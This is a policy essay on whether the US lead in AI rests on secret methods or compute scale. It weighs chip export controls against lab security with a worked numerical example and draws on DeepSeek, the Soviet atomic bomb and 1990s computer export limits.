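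Oversight of compute raises a much milder version of the same problem. A company that tells a regulator how many chips it has, or how many operations a training run took, reveals something about its strategy but doesn't help a rival do the same with fewer chips. If secrets matter more than scale, the most useful evidence about danger is also the most valuable to competitors, so companies will have a genuine reason to withhold it, and also a convenient excuse.

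### The dispute and US-China talks

The dispute over the source of the American lead has also become a diplomatic issue. Reuters reported in November that American and Chinese officials discussed distillation at talks in July, where the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

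Washington then publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation in September and restricted their use of overseas data centres in November, and Beijing warned of countermeasures. These events show that distillation took up some of the two governments' attention and that both sides hardened their positions afterwards, but not that they would otherwise have reached a safety agreement.

The dispute could still make an agreement harder to reach. An agreement that limits training would need inspectors to count chips, and Beijing may see the count as another way for Washington to enforce its export controls. Accusations of theft also make it harder to agree to share knowledge, because an American government that believes China is already taking its companies' methods will be reluctant to offer more.

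Other governments are trying to keep a separate discussion of safety going. The British government told Parliament on 3 December that G7 foreign ministers had discussed AI safety risks in November, and that its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the Miami meeting of the G20, which, unlike the G7, includes China. The United States and China may find it easier to start with standards for testing finished models than with limits on training, since a developer can show that a model passes a test without revealing how many chips it used or which methods it discovered.

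## What goes wrong when policy assumes the wrong answer?

Governments have to choose policies before they know whether the American lead rests on secrets or scale. Chip controls and lab security both have downsides, which remain even if the policy protects the wrong thing. How sure a government needs to be before choosing one depends on how serious each policy's downsides are.

### A worked example

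As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the leader is 12 months ahead. If the lead rests mainly on scale, nine of those months come from compute and three from private methods. If it rests mainly on secrets, the split is reversed. Chip controls preserve half of the months from compute, and lab security preserves half of the months from methods. Rivals eventually erase the rest.

| Policy | Months left if the lead rests on scale | Months left if it rests on secrets |
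|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Lab security | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the wrong policy costs three months. If p is the probability that the lead rests on scale, the expected results are:

chip controls = 4.5p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 3p

lab security = 1.5p + 4.5(1 − p) = 4.5 − 3p

These are equal when p is 50%. Above that, chip controls are the better choice, and below it lab security is. A government at 50% can expect to keep three months whichever it picks. If it could find out the true source first, it would always keep 4.5 months, so finding out would be worth 1.5 months. For a government that is already 90% sure, finding out would be worth only 0.3 months.

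Costs move the 50% mark. Strict security slows research and chip controls encourage a rival chip industry, and one can express both costs as months of lead:

break-even probability = 50% + (cost of chip controls − cost of lab security) ÷ 6

If one policy costs three months more than the other, the cheaper one is at least as good whatever the source of the lead.

Distillation reduces how much of the lead either lab security or chip controls can preserve, which makes any difference in their costs more important. It probably weakens lab security more than it weakens chip controls, because a distiller still needs chips. McGuire argues in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) that the US probably can't stop distillation completely, so it should deny Chinese labs the computing power for the parts of training they can't distil.

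| Change to the example | Chip controls are better if the chance that the lead rests on scale is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Lab security costs one month more | 33% |
| Chip controls cost one month more | 67% |
| Lab security costs one month more, and distillation undoes a third of what either policy preserves | 25% |
| Costs are equal, and distillation undoes half of what lab security preserves | 17% |

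In the last case, a government should choose lab security over chip controls only if it is more than 83% sure that the lead depends on secrets.

A government can also combine chip controls with lab security. If lab security itself shortens the lead by one month, adding it to chip controls is always worthwhile, because it preserves at least 1.5 months. If it shortens the lead by two months, adding it is worthwhile only if the chance that the lead comes from scale is below 83%. A wrong guess about the source of the lead therefore matters most when the policies themselves use up a lot of it.

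Compute and methods are separate in the example, but labs use compute to discover methods. Chip controls would therefore protect some of the months of lead attributed to secrets, while lab security does much less to protect a lead in chips. This is another reason to lean towards chip controls when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Chip controls when the lead rests on secrets

If secrets matter most, chip controls cost American companies sales while Chinese labs catch up by learning the methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of China's AI chip market before the controls. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and expected it to fall to about 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. Sales did not recover when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell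 the H200, because by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

Market shares in China exaggerate both Nvidia's loss and Huawei's gain. As long as AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell customers elsewhere much of what it can't sell in China. Huawei has captured half of a market that is short of chips, and its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

In the longer term, chip restrictions create a stronger competitor. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei would start selling its Ascend 960 chips in 2027 and was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observed in early 2025 that US policymakers had already come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside. That trade-off may be reasonable if the AI lead comes from chips, but poor if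 it comes from methods.

Controls can also reduce what outsiders know about China's chip industry. Washington wanted Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing chipmaking machines already installed in Chinese factories. According to Rhodium Group, the companies objected that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work, and that the companies would no longer see how Chinese factories were using the machines or improving production. The companies had a commercial interest in objecting, but such a control could plausibly both speed up a rival and hide its progress.

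Chip controls can also create false confidence. When the controls began in late 2022, some experts thought the US was at least three years ahead (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Epoch AI put the average gap over the next three years at seven months. Officials who judge the lead by counting chips can miss a leak of methods.

They can also miss dangerous systems that need few chips. Gupta and Reddie call the result "misplaced reassurance". One of their examples is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find and target radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

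### Locked-down labs when the lead rests on scale

The opposite mistake is to guard the labs' secrets while letting rivals buy the chips they lack. Vetting researchers, restricting their access to each other's work and limiting their travel would drive some away and slow the rest, to protect methods that weren't the main reason for the lead.

A government that believed secrets were decisive might also see little harm in selling chips, and those sales may be a bigger loss than the slower research. In the earlier example, a 10% slowdown in algorithmic progress set the leader back about half a month a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, selling China the B30A could shorten the American lead by nearly 11 months, based on IFP's compute ratios.

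Secrecy would also make the mistake harder to discover. Officials could learn that scale mattered more only if they knew how much of each new model's improvement came from compute and how much from methods, and a lab under strict secrecy would have a strong argument for not telling them. Toner warned the Senate that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" to withhold information about risks.

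She also warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, since security at American labs can't stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

People drew opposite conclusions about chip controls from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. In December 2024, DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only $5.6 million for V3, the model it built R1 from. It charged about 4% as much for R1 as OpenAI charged for o1.

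Many commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might even be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity forced DeepSeek's engineers to use chips efficiently while American labs with plentiful chips had little reason to. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the more efficient methods.

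This argument holds only if the controls left DeepSeek short of chips and the shortage caused its innovations. Both claims are doubtful. In testimony to a House committee, Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the trading firm it came from. Such firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to make them faster. DeepSeek might therefore have sought the same efficiency gains even without export controls.

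RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that if having less compute led to better research, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field. It attributes part of DeepSeek's success to slow rule-making. The Commerce Department realised within a month that its October 2022 rules let Nvidia sell the H800, but took until October 2023 to close the gap.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the release made controls more important. He argued that V3's low cost was not unusual. He guessed that algorithmic progress was cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, and he put V3 about a factor of two behind the best American models. By those estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, and he thought DeepSeek had at best matched that trend. He expected American labs to spend the same savings on better models.

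Amodei also pointed to DeepSeek's reported stock of about 50,000 H100, H800 and H20 chips. He argued that the mix showed the controls were "actually working and adapting", because without them DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s.

But he also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, and guessed that those companies had only two or three times as many chips. If so, R1 couldn't show that a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back. RAND, by contrast, cites DeepSeek's founder, who named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Both may be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for R1 but not for the models it wanted to build next. Ball (2025) wrote more cautiously in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that R1 didn't invalidate the controls but did expose weaknesses in American AI policy.

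Events since then have counted against the idea that scarcity made Chinese labs stronger. DeepSeek was at most about four months behind the frontier with R1, but about eight months behind with V4 Pro. Moonshot did better, but it trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, with the help of data distilled from American models, according to a White House statement cited in Froman and McGuire's interview.

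The strongest evidence came in November 2026, when Washington restricted overseas computing and Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal. The same month, Tencent announced that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites an analyst at Counterpoint Research who blames the chip controls. A company might blame the controls for delays it caused itself, but several Chinese companies have now reported trouble at once.

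None of this vindicates the controls as they stood in January 2025. Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, yet the gap between American and Chinese models was still about five to seven months in the summer of 2026. The controls left overseas data centres open to Chinese labs, which used them. Later evidence therefore supports both the view that Chinese labs need more chips and the critics' complaint that the controls were easy to get around. It doesn't show how much of the American lead comes from methods, because a lab can be short of both chips and methods.

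### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American experts had expected.

| Who made the estimate | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project | End of the war | In about 20 years |
| A group of scientists | 1946 | About 1951 |
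| Arthur Compton, Nobel-winning physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The estimates by the scientists and Compton come from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves based his estimate on scale. According to War on the Rocks, he believed Soviet industry couldn't give its scientists the support they needed to build a bomb. American analysts also underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises a book by historian Michael Gordin, notes that commentators didn't realise the Soviet Union had 40% of the world's known reserves or could make good use of German uranium.

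Secrecy also failed. Lobner writes that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki because of wartime espionage. According to TIME, a RAND report found that the Soviet Union could not have been too far behind American knowledge by 1945, and suggested that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb took so long.

The Soviets had stolen much of the atomic bomb's design by the end of the war, but they still needed four years to obtain the uranium, build the plants and make the plutonium. Having to build industrial capacity slowed them down, though by far less than Groves had expected. By analogy, chip controls would keep some value even if American labs' methods leaked.

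The CIA's record also shows the danger of overconfidence. In 1946 its analysts estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, and repeated this five days before the Soviet test. The CIA's own history describes the projections as becoming "more precise but less accurate". Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, attributes the errors partly to tight Soviet security and partly to analysts who treated the nuclear question as marginal. Gordin credits the US Air Force with getting the date right, so a better estimate was available inside the government.

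The American lead in atomic bombs didn't guarantee a long lead in hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, American analysts could barely see the Soviet programme before it succeeded, whereas anyone can test Chinese models when they come out. Officials are therefore less likely to misjudge the size of the AI gap by years, although they can still misjudge its cause. Second, the Soviet Union had to reach a fixed goal only once to end the monopoly, but a Chinese lab that matches today's best American model will be behind again when the next one appears.

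### Computer export limits in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the US limited exports of powerful computers using a measure called millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the TPP scores in today's chip rules, it combined a machine's peak speed with the length of the numbers it processed. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Military buyers in the third tier, which included China and Russia, needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, while civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

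Ordinary computers soon reached the export limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with pictures of tanks because the export rules treated it as a supercomputer. A buyer could also link many uncontrolled machines together. NASA researchers had shown this in 1994 with Beowulf, a cluster they built from 16 ordinary PCs.

The government had to keep raising the limits. For third-tier countries, it allowed 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, an increase of roughly 1.7x a year. For part of this period, Congress made officials wait 180 days before an increase could take effect, so the limits lagged behind the computers on sale. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure.

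The limits caused two of the problems that critics expect from today's chip controls. American manufacturers had to seek licences for increasingly ordinary products, and a limit on single machines gave false reassurance once buyers could build clusters. Computer makers also pressed for the increases in the limits, which fits Gupta and Reddie's argument that numerical limits are easy to renegotiate.

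Today's chip controls have a firmer basis than the limits on fast computers in the 1990s. Very few companies can make the processors and memory for frontier AI, whereas many could supply the parts for a fast computer in the 1990s. Buyers at that time also often needed only a fixed amount of computing power, for example to run a particular weapons simulation. Once ordinary computers could run it, limits on faster ones no longer mattered for that purpose. A lab at the AI frontier needs roughly as much compute as its rivals, so having less still hurts it even if its chips are better than last year's.

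Compute thresholds for AI models have more in common with the old computer limits, because they are meant to catch a fixed level of danger. They also have to keep up with faster change. Even the lowest common estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, is well above the 1.7x a year at which the government raised the computer limits.

### Measures that help under both answers

Some measures are worth taking even if nobody can settle the source of the lead. Protecting model weights is the clearest case. In the worked example, stealing a model's weights would close the whole 12-month gap to that model, wherever the lead came from.

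Weights are also easier to protect than methods. To help labs protect them, Toner recommends that the government share more intelligence about attackers and make sure slow security clearances don't keep lab employees from seeing it.

Another measure is to check large customers of cloud and AI companies. A Chinese lab can rent thousands of chips abroad and send millions of prompts to an American model, so both kinds of seller need to know who their customers really are. Chatham House, which also wants checks on cloud users, warns that controls leave gaps between jurisdictions when countries adopt them one at a time.

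The same problem arises between companies. Constantin reported that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models, which suggests that checks need to cover every company with a model worth copying. American AI companies already share some information about distillers, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of breaking antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. Checks will still block some honest customers, which is a reason to apply them only to very large purchases.

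Governments should also measure the gap regularly. CAISI and Britain's AISI already test individual Chinese models, but they should repeat the same tests every few months and report the gap as a range rather than a single number. They should report results for cyber, mathematics and coding separately, and include tasks that developers can't train for. The CIA's experience suggests they should publish minority estimates too. A few rounds of testing would cost very little compared with a mistaken chip policy, and would show whether the gap changes after a new chip rule.

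To learn what drives progress, governments need confidential reports from the labs. A lab could report numbers without describing its methods. For each new flagship model, it could give the compute it used for experiments and training, the date it finished the model, and its estimate of how much compute last year's methods would have needed for the same result. If several labs reported on the same basis, officials could see how much their efficiency differed and how quickly the differences disappeared. They would still have to estimate the efficiency of Chinese labs from outside.

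Toner lists several kinds of information that labs should share, including data on how far they have automated their own research, and says they overlap very little with trade secrets. That seems too optimistic for research automation, since Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence on this subject. Toner's other suggestions could reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor can examine sensitive material at the company under a confidentiality agreement, and the government can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to send information through secure channels. She also points out that these secrets are already stored on company systems that are vulnerable to espionage. The relevant question is therefore how much risk one more well-guarded copy adds.

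### Which mistakes can a government undo?

A lab can't recall a leaked method and the US can't take back a chip it has sold, but the effect of either on the lead can still fade.

Suppose a one-off sale doubles a follower's compute, and the follower would otherwise triple its compute every year. At tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the sale brings it 3.6 months closer to the leader. A year later, the follower has four times its original compute instead of three, and the benefit has fallen to 1.5 months. After two years, it is about half a month. A leaked method that doubles efficiency also brings the follower 3.6 months closer, but only until it would have found the method anyway. If that would have taken nine months, the leak has no effect on the lead after nine months.

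Letting the follower buy chips every year helps it much more than a single sale would, because each purchase renews the benefit. A temporary advantage also fades only if the follower does nothing lasting with it. If extra chips or a stolen method helped the follower automate its research several months sooner, the advantage could grow instead.

Changes to industries and careers last longer than the policies that cause them. Washington can lift a chip control in a day, but Nvidia's experience with the H200 shows that the customers may not return. A lab can likewise relax its security rules without getting back the researchers who left because of them. Both mistakes do more harm the longer they continue.

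Some of this damage has already been done. Lifting the chip controls today would probably not restore Nvidia's old market share or persuade Beijing to stop supporting Huawei, so a government deciding whether to keep the controls should count only the harm it can still avoid. That makes the case for keeping them stronger than the original case for introducing them. Strict personnel controls are different because most of the harm they would do to American labs has not yet happened.

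When the evidence is uncertain, a government can also favour choices it can reverse later. A lab can still publish a paper after holding it back for six months, but it can't make the method secret again once the paper is out. Renting chips to a Chinese company is easier to reverse than selling them, because the data centre can end the contract. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so the government would have to act before the training run finished.
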